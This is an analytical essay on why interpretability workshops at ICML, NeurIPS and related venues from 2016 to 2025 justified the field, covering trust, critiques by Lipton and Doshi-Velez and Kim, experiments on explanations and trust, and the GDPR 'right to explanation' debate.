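# Why interpretability workshops said interpretability mattered: calls for papers from 2016 to 2025

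## What counts as a stated motivation, and which workshops left a record?

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to make a model's workings or outputs understandable to people. Some researchers use "explainability" to mean nearly the same thing. Researchers in the field meet at a few large conferences: the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS, or NIPS until 2018), the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), and their counterparts in computer vision and language processing. Since 2016 they have run interpretability workshops there, usually one-day meetings alongside the main programme. The organisers of each workshop publish a call for papers, a short text inviting submissions and explaining the workshop's purpose. Together, the calls are a chronological record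 of the reasons people in the field gave publicly for doing this work.

### Why a trained network is a black box

A neural network learns from examples how to turn an input into an output, without anyone writing the rules. Suppose a hospital wants to know which pneumonia patients are in danger. Engineers give a network the records of past patients as lists of numbers (age, temperature, blood tests). The network multiplies these by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, passes the sums through a simple function, and repeats this over several layers to produce a single risk score. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the scores fit what happened to those patients. Researchers call the network a black box because the engineers can print out every weight and still not see why a particular patient scored low.

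Now suppose that patients with some chronic illness did unusually well in those records because doctors had rushed them into intensive care. The network would learn that the illness lowers the risk, and a hospital that trusted the score might send such patients home. In a talk abstract in the NIPS (2016) workshop book, the computer scientist Rich Caruana described a real pneumonia project in which surprising patterns in the data had kept complex models out of use. His remedy was a generalized additive model, which, roughly, calculates a separate contribution for each measurement and adds the contributions up. A person can inspect each contribution and remove any that is absurd.

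Caruana's model is readable from the start. Other researchers try to explain a black box after training. Mechanistic interpretability is the most ambitious version of this second approach. The ICML 2024 workshop's organisers define it on their website as reverse engineering the algorithms inside a network into mechanisms people can understand. Researchers do this by studying the weights and the activations (the values that pass through the network as it handles an input), often in search of "circuits", groups of components that together produce some behaviour.

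The word "interpretability" covers all of this, and its vagueness bothered people early. In the same 2016 workshop book, Finale Doshi-Velez compared wanting interpretability to wanting "good predictions", reasonable but useless until someone turns it into a concrete need. Motivations matter partly because someone who wants a doctor to accept a prediction and someone who wants to find a bug need different things from an explanation, even if both ask for "interpretability".

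A stated motivation here means a reason for doing interpretability research that organisers put into words, whatever their private reasons were. An organiser who writes that doctors need causal explanations before they act on a prediction has stated a motivation, but one who only lists "causality" as a welcome topic has not.

### How a workshop comes about

A workshop starts as a proposal, months before its call for papers appears. For its 2025 conference, NeurIPS (2025) opened workshop applications on 14 April, closed them on 30 May and announced decisions on 4 July. The successful organisers then had until 22 September to collect papers, review them and notify the authors, for a meeting on 6 or 7 December. During those weeks, organisers set up a website, post the call there and send it to mailing lists.

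Competition for workshop places is stiff. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2025*, by Gomez Rodriguez, Fung and Papamarkou, allows three pages for the proposal and two for the organisers' credentials. Reviewers write assessments, then the workshop chairs decide by consensus rather than simply adding up scores. The chairs want to know whether the community will find the topic exciting and useful, and how the workshop differs from the hundreds before it. They also ask organisers to list the problems they hope to see solved and explain why they matter. In 2024, ICML asked for two pages and published ten criteria, starting with fit for ICML, potential impact and novelty. Organisers had to explain why the workshop would appeal to ICML audiences. Andrew Gordon Wilson, one of the three ICML chairs who selected workshops that year, had co-organised interpretability events at NIPS in 2016 and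 2017.

Calls therefore claim importance partly because the application required it. Everyone who got a workshop under these rules had to make such a claim, so the informative part is the kind of importance they chose.

What the conference asked of organisers also changed over the years. NIPS (2017) announced that it was particularly keen on symposia about the broader impact of machine learning in society. Written guidance for NeurIPS proposals goes back at least to *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2022* (Sedghi, Lin and colleagues). *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues) added a tagline of up to 140 characters for prospective attendees and a "Why now?" criterion, under which organisers explain what may go wrong if the workshop doesn't happen this year. Any urgency in a NeurIPS text from 2026 on needs discounting, because organisers were asked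 to argue for it.

Rejected workshop proposals don't produce calls for papers, so the record covers only accepted workshops. The calls alone can't show whether organisers also toned down their wording to get through selection.

### The texts that survive

Organisers write several texts for one workshop, each for a different reader, and sometimes a text reaches readers it wasn't written for. On the conference's public page for the ICML 2026 workshop, Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* still begins "We propose a third Workshop". They mention that the previous one drew over 600 attendees and argue that the subject matters to several topics at ICML. All of this is aimed at the people who select workshops. In an e-mail to possible contributors, Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026), the organisers went straight to the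 link and the deadlines.

Some workshops were also described in texts for other audiences. *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop Happening at ICML 2024*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for people who work on alignment (making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend), calls the workshop a "lagging indicator" of the field's growing academic legitimacy. Such a remark would be unusual in a conference programme. *The First Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision* is a funding request for a workshop at the 2025 Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR), posted on Manifund, a site where projects look for funders.

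The worst gap in the record is the call for the first Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI), held at ICML in 2016. No copy has been found. Only the *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2016) remains, and it gives the papers, the date, the place and five invited speakers, but no rationale. The record for 2018 is only slightly better, with the *Proceedings of the 2018 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning* (2018) and a call that consists of submission rules. For 2017, ICML's *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)* page still has a full argument for the work.

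WHI did not run separately in 2019 because Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) merged it with a workshop on interactive data analysis to form *Human In the Loop Learning (HILL)*. When WHI returned in 2020, *5th ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning (WHI)*, by Weller, Xiang and colleagues, reused the opening of the 2017 abstract almost word for word, changing "predictive models" to "AI systems". That opening is therefore weaker evidence of what people thought in 2020 than new text would be.

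Some calls exist only as copies. The NIPS 2017 symposium left a proceedings page, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), and an abstract on the conference site, but its call is available only in a repost by someone outside the committee. In NIPS's *Interpretable Machine Learning* abstract, the organisers mention interest in the representations that models learn, and in the call they add the decisions that models make. In the e-mailed call for NIPS's *Transparent and Interpretable Machine Learning in Safety Critical Environments*, also from 2017, one line breaks off in the middle of a word and its ending appears at the bottom of the topic list. Yadav (2024), in *[CFP] NeurIPS'24 Workshop : Interpretability in Action*, gives the 2024 workshop one title in the subject line and another in the body.

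| Year | Conference and workshop | Organisers | Kind of text that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | ICML, WHI (1st) | Been Kim, Dmitry Malioutov, Kush Varshney | Proceedings page; call missing |
| 2016 | ICML, Visualization for Deep Learning | — | Workshop site with call |
| 2016 | NIPS, Interpretable Machine Learning for Complex Systems | Andrew Gordon Wilson, Been Kim, William Herlands | Abstract in the workshop book and on the conference site |
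| 2017 | ICML, WHI (2nd) | Been Kim, Dmitry Malioutov, Kush Varshney, Adrian Weller | Abstract on the conference site |
| 2017 | NIPS, Interpretable Machine Learning (symposium) | Andrew Gordon Wilson, Jason Yosinski, Patrice Simard, Rich Caruana, William Herlands | Conference abstract; proceedings page; reposted call |
| 2017 | NIPS, Transparent and Interpretable Machine Learning in Safety Critical Environments | Alessandra Tosi, Alfredo Vellido, Mauricio Álvarez | E-mailed call |
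| 2018 | ICML, WHI (3rd) | Been Kim, Kush Varshney, Adrian Weller | Proceedings page; submission rules |
| 2019 | ICML, Human In the Loop Learning (with the 4th WHI) | Sarah Bird, Joseph Gonzalez, Yangqing Jia, Been Kim, Kush Varshney, Xin Wang (two people of that name), Adrian Weller, Fisher Yu, Shanghang Zhang | Abstract on the conference site |
| 2020 | ICML, WHI (5th) | Adrian Weller, Alice Xiang, Amit Dhurandhar, Been Kim, Dennis Wei, Kush Varshney, Umang Bhatt | Abstract on the conference site |
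| 2024 | ICML, Mechanistic Interpretability | Fazl Barez, Mor Geva, Lawrence Chan, Atticus Geiger, Kayo Yin, Neel Nanda, Max Tegmark | Workshop site with call; forum post |
| 2024 | NeurIPS, Interpretable AI | Chhavi Yadav and others | E-mailed call |
| 2025 | CVPR, Mechanistic Interpretability for Vision | — | Funding proposal |
| 2025 | NeurIPS, Mechanistic Interpretability | Neel Nanda and others | E-mailed announcement; workshop site |
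| 2026 | ICML, Mechanistic Interpretability (for comparison) | Andrew Lee, Ivan Arcuschin Moreno | Proposal text on the conference site; e-mailed call |

A dash marks a committee with no confirmed list of names. The table doesn't list every workshop, so interpretability workshops may have taken place even in years it leaves empty. The language-processing conferences, for instance, have their own series. ICLR is absent from the early years because it seems to have had no workshops then. Araujo, Dieng and colleagues, who chair its 2026 workshops, count that year as the eighth with workshops, which puts the first in 2019 if ICLR skipped none.

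### What a call can show

Workshop organisers want a conference slot and then submissions, so a call is good evidence of what they thought would persuade selectors or attract contributors, but poor evidence of what any of them privately believed. A committee of three to ten people signs the text, and an outsider can't tell who wrote which sentence or who merely let it pass. Omissions are harder still to interpret, because an organiser may leave out a worry that seems too obvious to mention or too strange for the audience. A call also doesn't show what the papers were about. The ICML 2024 workshop accepted 93 papers, and their authors had their own motives.

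*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2021) is a precedent for reading justifications systematically. It covers the 100 most-cited papers from ICML and NeurIPS in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues argue that researchers write conference papers to win the community's approval, so the papers reveal what researchers believe the community values. This argument also applies quite well to calls for papers.

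Six annotators read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper, more than 3,500 sentences in all. They graded how far each paper tied its project to a need of society and how far it discussed possible harms. They also marked every value that a sentence presented as desirable, starting from a list of seven ethical principles and user rights and adding new values as they found them, for a final total of 59. Two annotators worked in parallel on 40% of the papers. They agreed on individual values 87% of the time, but their chance-corrected agreement was only moderate, at 0.45. The chance-corrected scores for the two graded questions were 0.60 and 0.79.

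Of the 100 papers, 68% mentioned no societal need, 17% named one without showing how the work served it, 11% made some effort to connect the two, and 4% connected them rigorously. Ninety-eight did not mention negative potential. The most common values were performance (96%), generalization (89%) and building on past work (88%), while autonomy, justice and respect for persons did not appear. Papers that mentioned real-world uses mostly did so in the introduction and rarely came back to them.

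Birhane and colleagues deliberately chose famous papers to allow for depth, and they don't claim that their percentages hold for the whole field. Other annotators might code some sentences differently. The percentages don't apply to calls for papers in any case, because workshop organisers, unlike people writing technical papers, can hardly avoid saying why the work matters.

They warn that the keyword searches and simple classifiers they tried favoured values that are easy to spot and missed or misread subtler ones. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) automates the task anyway, to cover many subfields over time, but analyses only abstracts. A few dozen short calls don't need automation, and a search for "safety" would group passages about hospital equipment with passages about human extinction.

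### The explicitness scale

To compare safety language across years, this reference uses a scale of its own, which no workshop and no earlier study has adopted:

- **0:** no safety language.
- **1:** the safety of an application, such as a vehicle or a medical treatment.
- **2:** AI safety, named as a field of research.
- **3:** misalignment (a system pursuing something its developers or users don't intend), deception (a model's outputs misleading people about what it knows, intends or has done), or lost oversight (people no longer able to check and correct the system).
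- **4:** catastrophic harm, on the scale of mass death or permanent loss of human control, or existential harm, its extreme form.

Each text gets its own level, set by the most explicit passage in the organisers' own words. The organisers of the 2017 workshop on safety-critical environments listed Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, among the speakers, but what readers know about his concerns does not affect the level. A frank forum post does not raise the level of the call it advertises.

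Vague terms are assigned low levels. "Safety-critical" is level 1 because it describes a setting where failure can injure someone. "High-stakes" is also level 1, which is a little generous, since the decision may be about a loan. "Undesirable behavior" could mean anything from a rude reply to sabotage, so it can't raise a text above level 1 unless the organisers name the behaviour. The same rule applies to "unintended". "Mission-critical" is a business term and doesn't count by itself. "Safe AI" or "AI safety" in a list of topics is enough for level 2, though it is still a topic and not a motivation. These rules apply to individual terms, not whole calls, because organisers who write "high-stakes" in one paragraph may write something much stronger in the next.

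This report applies the scale without the second annotator and agreement rate that Birhane and colleagues used, so a difference of one level between two calls deserves little weight.

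## Why did the first interpretability workshops appeal to trust?

Among the texts that survive from WHI, only the 2017 abstract contains a full argument for the research. In the abstract for ICML's *Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Been Kim, Dmitry Malioutov, Kush Varshney and Adrian Weller base this argument on the people who might use a model. Doctors choose treatments, judges set prison sentences, and business executives decide which markets to enter and which companies to buy. Predictive models increasingly supported these decisions, which can have profound consequences. But the fashionable models of the time, such as deep neural networks, were black boxes that offered "little comfort to decision makers". The organisers conclude that researchers must develop models that are interpretable as well as accurate if predictions are to be "adopted, trusted, and safely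 used".

Written out in steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Some people make decisions with serious consequences, and they increasingly use predictive models to do it.
2. The most accurate models are often black boxes.
3. Black boxes make decision makers uneasy.
4. So decision makers will adopt, trust and safely use predictions only if the models are interpretable.

The organisers' conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that people who understand a model will rely on it when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Unease explains why a judge might ignore a black box, but it doesn't show that the judge would be right to rely on a readable model. If understanding only made people feel better, hospitals would adopt and trust models without making patients any safer.

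The organisers also have to assume that only interpretability could justify trusting a model. Doctors prescribe paracetamol because trials have shown that it relieves pain, although pharmacologists still argue about how. A hospital could in principle trust a black-box model because trials had shown that it worked.

At the end of the abstract, the organisers write that interpretable models are how machine learning "can have impact on consequential real-world applications". On this view, distrust is an obstacle to adoption, and the organisers don't consider that a doctor may have a good reason to distrust a model. This is a short text written for other researchers, so it would be unfair to read too much into it, but it suggests that the organisers wanted trust for the sake of machine learning as well as for patients and defendants.

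### What the organisers kept and what they added

The trust argument may have been new in 2017. A three-sentence description of the first WHI survives in ICML's *All workshops at a glance* (2016), and it doesn't mention trust, doctors or judges. The organisers' reason for holding the workshop was that it was "a very exciting time" to study interpretable machine learning. Researchers were starting to build interpretable models using the same advances in optimisation and statistics that had made black boxes possible. The organisers may have written about trust in the call for papers, which is missing.

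In a paper for the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning, Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin gave trust as their first reason for interpretability, since people train models, deploy them and use their predictions. At the same workshop, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman presented a paper on European data-protection law, and Zachary Lipton presented one that questioned most of the reasons people were giving for interpretability.

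The organisers kept the sentence about an exciting time after they dropped the mention of doctors and judges. They reused the opening that contains it in 2020, so four years after the first workshop they were still describing advances that were "now also starting to be exploited".

The 2018 submission rules contain no explanation of why interpretability matters, so there are no reasons to compare with those in other calls. IJCAI's *Workshops* (2018), the workshop programme of the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, lists WHI as part of a three-day "Fairness, Interpretability, and Explainability Federation of Workshops", alongside workshops on fairness and accountability, on explainable AI and on interpretable deep learning. Perhaps the organisers thought the federation's name made further justification unnecessary, but that is a guess. Trust was still on the programme.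 Judging by its title, the opening paper in the *Proceedings of the 2018 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning*, by Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach, is about whether a model's stated accuracy affects people's trust in it. Because the 2019 workshop was a merged one, its text is a poor guide to what WHI's own organisers thought.

The organisers added new material in 2020. In their abstract on the ICML site, they called interpretability a "key bridge" to other branches of AI such as reasoning and planning. In the e-mailed call, they announced a special focus on "Interpretability in Practice" and asked what lawyers, policymakers, finance experts and medical professionals need. They kept all ten topics from 2017, two of them slightly reworded, and added three: experience of deploying interpretability at scale, transparent models for auditability, and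 interdisciplinary work on transparency. The invited speakers included Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, Mason Kortz of Harvard Law School and Li Xuchun of the Monetary Authority of Singapore.

Neither of these texts uses the word "trust". The 2017 text described doctors as needing to feel comfortable, whereas the 2020 text describes medical professionals as having requirements, and an auditor can check a model without being comfortable with it. The argument seems to have improved, but both texts are short, and the organisers may have cut the older passage to save space.

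Klaus-Robert Müller, Andrea Vedaldi, Lars Kai Hansen, Wojciech Samek and Grégoire Montavon held a workshop on interpreting deep learning at NIPS in 2017, and gave different reasons for interpretability. They wrote that in medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, someone has to guarantee that a model relies on the right features of its input. They also wanted to improve models by finding their biases and failures, and to help scientists form hypotheses. Their call lists five topics, including "interpretability for making ML socially acceptable".

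Strictly, that phrase is a topic and not a stated motivation, though it implies a purpose. It is also the frankest wording in any of these texts. People can accept a bad technology or reject a good one, so a researcher who aims to make machine learning acceptable hasn't yet promised to make it worth accepting.

| Text | Reasons the organisers give | "Trust" | Explicitness level |
|---|---|---|---|
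| WHI 2016, description | New methods make the research possible | No | 0 |
| WHI 2017, abstract | Decision makers need predictions they can adopt, trust and use safely | Yes | 1 |
| WHI 2018, call | None | No | 0 |
| WHI 2020, abstract | New methods; a bridge to reasoning and planning | No | 0 |
| WHI 2020, e-mailed call | The needs of particular professions | No | 0 |
| NIPS 2017, interpreting deep learning | Reliance on the right features; finding biases and failures; scientific hypotheses | No | 1 |

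The 2017 WHI abstract reaches level 1 because the organisers write "safely used" about decisions such as medical treatment. The NIPS workshop reaches it because its organisers mention diagnosis and self-driving cars. None of these organisers names AI safety as a field, but the organisers of the NIPS 2017 symposium *Interpretable Machine Learning* did when they wrote "safe AI" in their abstract.

### Two analyses from inside the field

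In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that few of the people who recommended interpretability said precisely what it was or why it mattered. Models are trained to make small errors on past data, which they can do by picking up correlations. He suggests that people ask for interpretability when they care about more than small errors on past data.

He found five aims in the literature: trust, causality (clues to what causes what), transferability (the model keeps working when conditions change), informativeness (help for a human decision maker beyond the prediction itself), and fair and ethical decisions.

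Trust proved hard to define. If it means confidence that a model will perform well, good test results should be enough and interpretability adds nothing. If it means feeling at ease, people might get that from an understanding that serves no purpose. Lipton also considers trust as a willingness to hand over control, which depends on which cases a model gets wrong as well as how many. If a model fails only where people fail too, little is lost by leaving it unsupervised. But a model that fails on cases people find easy needs someone to watch over it, even if its overall accuracy is higher. WHI's organisers didn't separate these meanings in 2017, a year after Lipton had presented the paper at their workshop.

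Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, come closer to supplying the missing premise. Kim co-organised WHI every year, so their argument is probably the nearest thing to a theory behind the calls. They argue that people want a system to be safe and fair as well as accurate, but often can't measure safety and fairness completely. Nobody can list every test that a semi-autonomous car should pass, or every hidden factor that might make a credit score discriminatory. Interpretability is a fallback in these cases, because if a system can explain its reasoning, a person can check whether that reasoning is sound.

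Doshi-Velez and Kim call the underlying condition incompleteness, and they distinguish it from uncertainty. Engineers may be unsure where a missile is, but they can calculate how unsure they are and reason with the number. A problem is incompletely specified when something that matters is missing from its formal statement, so that no calculation can take account of it. They describe five scenarios in which this happens:

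- **Scientific understanding:** a person wants knowledge, and no one can write down a complete formula for it.
- **Safety:** no one can test a complex system on every input it might meet.
- **Ethics:** people want to rule out discrimination but can't list all its forms in advance.
- **Mismatched objectives:** the system optimises a stand-in for the real goal.
- **Trade-offs:** two goals compete, and nobody knows exactly how much of one to give up for the other.

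In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim argued that nobody needs an explanation when a problem is completely specified or errors hardly matter. Their examples are advertising servers, machines that sort mail by postal code, and systems that keep aircraft from colliding. They also gave an ICML tutorial that year, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, and promised in its abstract to describe when interpretability is needed and when it is not.

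The aircraft example is a problem for the 2017 WHI argument because it shows that grave consequences alone don't make interpretability necessary. A wrong steering decision could cause a collision, yet pilots and passengers accept the collision-avoidance system because engineers have studied the problem thoroughly and tested the solution. Doshi-Velez and Kim's account implies that the doctor needs an interpretable model only if testing leaves out something that matters. This is often true in medicine, but the organisers needed to include it in their argument.

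### A loan model on both lists

Suppose a bank trains a model on its past loans to predict which applicants will default. The model does well on loans the bank held back for testing. Should a loan officer trust it?

Four of Lipton's aims correspond to specific questions the officer could ask. The first is causality. The model may have learned that people who recently moved house default more often, but the officer can't tell from this whether moving causes the defaults or whether losing a job causes both. The second is transferability, because applicants may learn to game the score. Lipton points out that borrowers can improve their debt ratio, a common ingredient in credit scores, by asking for a higher credit limit and spending no more than before. They are no better able to repay, so a model that worked on past applicants starts to fail on new ones. The third is informativeness. The officer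 might want to see similar past cases alongside the score, to weigh against the documents on the desk. The fourth is fairness, since the model may be using postcode as a proxy for race.

Trust is the fifth aim, and it is hard to say what it adds to the others. Whether an officer should trust the model depends entirely on whether they have good answers to the other questions.

Of the scenarios Doshi-Velez and Kim list, scientific understanding hardly concerns the bank, though it might matter to an economist who studies debt. Physical safety matters less to the bank than it would to a carmaker. The other scenarios fit well. The bank can forbid discrimination but can't list every form it might take. It trained the model to predict default, but its real goal is presumably profit, perhaps combined with avoiding financial ruin for its customers. To check for racial discrimination, it needs data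 on race, which applicants may prefer to keep private, so it has to trade fairness off against privacy.

Doshi-Velez and Kim treat trust as one of the qualities people want from a system, along with fairness and reliability, and don't include it among the five scenarios. The loan example suggests they were right. It also shows that the bank could compare approval rates between groups and retest the model on this year's loans without interpretability. Reading the model is most useful for problems nobody thought to measure, such as the credit-limit trick before anyone had noticed it.

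### Does understanding a model produce warranted trust?

Lipton returned to the subject in *"The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!"* (2017), a short paper whose title is an example of the claims he objected to. He thought the discomfort behind such claims was well founded, since it is reasonable to wonder whether software that doesn't know what a loan is should decide who gets one. But he denied that a research field could be founded on "the doctor won't accept it". Researchers would first have to find out what doctors won't accept, what they want instead, and whether that is reasonable and feasible. The 2017 WHI abstract is weak by this standard, because its organisers assert that doctors, judges and executives are uncomfortable without citing any evidence.

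One early experiment supported the organisers' view that understanding a model helps people decide whether to trust it. For *"Why Should I Trust You?"* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. All the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, so it learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Ten of the students trusted the model at first, but only three did after seeing explanations that marked the parts of each picture behind the prediction. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

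This is an example of warranted trust, or in this case warranted distrust. But the study was small and had no control group, and the flaw was obvious once the snow was highlighted. The students were also judging whether a model was good, as an engineer would, whereas a doctor treating a patient has to decide whether to follow a single prediction.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested something closer to the doctor's position in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, first circulated in 2018 and published in 2021. They ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 participants and registered their plans in advance. In the first, 1,250 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two or eight features of an apartment, and its calculation was either visible or hidden. A further group worked without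 a model. The models all gave the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour between the groups using them had to come from the presentation.

For each apartment, participants first guessed what the model would predict, then saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the transparent model with two features were best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better, but the experimenters found no sign that they followed it more closely. More worryingly, when the model made large mistakes on unusual apartments, people who could see its workings were less able to notice and correct for them than people with a black box. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra information overloaded these participants.

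Understanding the model neither made people rely on it more nor made them more selective about when to rely on it, so both halves of the missing premise fail here. The participants were not estate agents or doctors, and mispricing an apartment would harm no one. A table of coefficients (the weights in a simple formula) is also only one way to make a model readable. But the model was linear and had two features, which is about as interpretable as a model can get.

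Bansal, Wu and colleagues studied explanations of individual predictions in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). Their participants judged the sentiment of reviews and answered questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's recommendation whether or not it was correct. This is arguably worse for the WHI argument than no effect, because people would adopt and trust the predictions, as the organisers hoped, but not use them safely.

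Defenders of interpretability have several replies, one of which Varshney himself offered at WHI in 2018, in a paper with four colleagues (*Proceedings of the 2018 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning*). They argue that the accuracy that matters is that of the model and the person together, since the person has information that the model lacks. This is their answer to the common objection that interpretability makes models less accurate. They treat a black box as giving the person only a yes or no, and an interpretable model as giving a finer-grained signal. Under these assumptions, they prove that a person makes better decisions with an interpretable model.

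The proof gives a reason why understanding should help, which the 2017 abstract lacked. But it assumes a person who combines all the information perfectly and can always ignore a useless detail, so extra information never hurts. It doesn't cover the people pricing apartments, who seem to have been hurt by extra information.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, disputes a different premise, that the best models are black boxes. When the data consist of meaningful, well-prepared features, as in most records of loans or arrests, she finds little difference in accuracy between complex models and much simpler ones. Even in computer vision, where deep learning has a large advantage, she thinks researchers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy. If she is right, a court loses very little accuracy by choosing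 a model that people can read, so the choice doesn't need large benefits to justify it. An experiment in which transparency brings no benefit would then be weaker evidence against transparent models, but one in which transparency makes mistakes harder to notice would still count against them.

*Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges* (Rudin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) concedes that interpretable models don't necessarily create trust and may well create distrust, but says they let people decide whether to trust. This is a much better claim than the one in the 2017 abstract, and it fits the students who stopped trusting the snow detector. It is also less likely to persuade a hospital, because people may reject a model they can read. It still needs evidence that people decide well, and the apartment experiments put that in doubt.

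People can also trust a model for its accuracy, without understanding it. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach followed up their WHI paper with *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019), which found that laypeople's trust depended on both the accuracy the experimenters announced and the accuracy the model showed in use.

The claim that explanations raise trust has held up moderately well since then. Atf and Lewis, in *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (2025), pooled 90 studies and found a positive correlation that was statistically significant but only moderate. They conclude that explainability contributes to trust but is not the main factor. This is decent support for the organisers' hope that people would trust interpretable models more. It doesn't show whether that trust was justified, because the correlation doesn't distinguish between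 trust in good models and trust in bad ones.

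## How much did the right to explanation and fairness figure in the calls?

The organisers of the first interpretability workshops hardly mentioned fairness or the right to explanation. This is odd, because by early 2017 researchers, government bodies and journalists were saying that EU data-protection law would soon give people a "right to explanation", meaning a right to learn why a computer had made a particular decision about them.

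In the 2017 WHI abstract on the ICML site, the organisers mention judges, but not any law that might govern the models judges use or the possibility that a model might treat black and white defendants differently. None of their ten topics concerns fairness. The organisers of the 2016 interpretability workshop at NIPS had, if anything, a better opportunity to raise fairness, because their main example was a model that predicts crime. They hoped it would lead to better public policy. Predictions like these can send police back to the same neighbourhoods repeatedly, but the organisers discuss only what the model might teach people about crime and how to make it more accurate.

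These omissions don't prove that either committee thought law and fairness unimportant, but both evidently felt able to justify a workshop without them.

### A five-page paper at WHI

Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman submitted a paper on the law to the first WHI and presented it in New York on 23 June 2016, according to the *Proceedings of the 2016 ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning*. It was the only one of the 24 papers with a title about law.

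*European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"* (Goodman and Flaxman, 2016) introduced machine-learning researchers to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Parliament had adopted that April and which would apply from 2018. The GDPR restricts decisions that computers make about people without human involvement, and it requires safeguards where it allows such decisions. Goodman and Flaxman noticed that the recitals, the numbered explanatory paragraphs at the front of an EU law, include an explanation of the decision among these safeguards. They concluded that the law would "create a 'right to explanation'".

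They thought an explanation should at least relate a model's input features to its predictions, so that someone could find out whether the model is less likely to recommend a loan when the applicant belongs to a minority. This is easy for a simple linear model, but they doubted that anyone could do it for a large neural network. Interpretability research would therefore soon be needed to comply with the law.

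Goodman and Flaxman devoted as much attention to discrimination. They said the law's restriction on using sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, creates a dilemma. If it covers only the sensitive data themselves, it is ineffective, because a bank can delete the column for race and still use postcodes, which often reveal race. If it also covers everything correlated with race, it may be infeasible, because the bank has to find and delete every such feature in a large dataset.

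The 2016 paper also mistakenly attributes a passage to the GDPR. Goodman and Flaxman quote an "Article 11" that begins "Member States shall provide", which is how EU legislators write a directive, a law that each country has to turn into national law. Yet they explain on the next page that the GDPR is a regulation and needs no national legislation. The wording matches Article 11 of a directive on police and criminal-justice data that the EU adopted alongside the GDPR, so they had probably opened the wrong document. The mistake matters for the argument about fairness because the article they quoted prohibits discriminatory profiling outright, while the corresponding article of the GDPR, Article 22, contains no such sentence.

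Goodman and Flaxman quoted the correct article when the paper came out in *AI Magazine* in 2017. They also stopped citing the recital as the source of the right, relied on Articles 13 and 14 instead, and wrote that the law "may also effectively create" a right to explanation. They added that companies could face fines of up to 20 million euros or 4% of global revenue, whichever is greater.

The bolder claim had already spread to *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, in which Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim wrote, "The need is urgent: recent European Union regulation will require algorithms" that significantly affect users to provide explanation by 2018. They cited the regulation itself, but their description of the algorithms it covers repeats Goodman and Flaxman's abstract almost word for word. Their second reason for urgency, the rapid growth of interpretability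 research, didn't depend on any reading of EU law.

Sandra Wachter and two colleagues posted a rebuttal online on 24 January 2017. Doshi-Velez and Kim were still working on their paper on 7 February, when they looked up "interpret" in a dictionary. They may not have seen the rebuttal, since few computer scientists follow law preprints.

In 2017, Kim wrote in a paper that regulation made work on interpretability urgent, but she also signed a WHI abstract that doesn't mention regulation. Perhaps her co-organisers were unconvinced, or they thought that mentioning doctors and judges would appeal to more people than mentioning a European statute.

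### What the GDPR gives a refused applicant

The legal argument is about a handful of provisions. Suppose a bank's software turns down a loan application and no employee looks at it.

- **Articles 13 and 14** require the bank to notify people about automated decisions of this kind when it collects their data. It must give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", and tell them what the processing means for them and what consequences to expect.
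- **Article 15** lets people ask for the same information themselves.
- **Article 22** gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that a computer makes alone, if these have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that national or EU law authorises. Where the bank relies on a contract or on consent, the applicant can at least demand that a human step in, give their own side of the story and contest the decision.
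- **Recital 71** repeats these safeguards and adds one more, "an explanation of the decision reached".

So the only passage that uses the word "explanation" is in the preamble.

*Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi, 2017) distinguishes explanations of how a system works in general from explanations of a single decision, and explanations given before a decision from those given after it. A lender can tell applicants in advance what types of data its scoring system uses, but it has to wait until after the decision to tell an applicant what score she got, which of her data counted and how heavily. The paper uses these distinctions to argue that the GDPR doesn't contain the "right to explanation" as public debate understood it, which was a right to an account of an individual decision after it was made.

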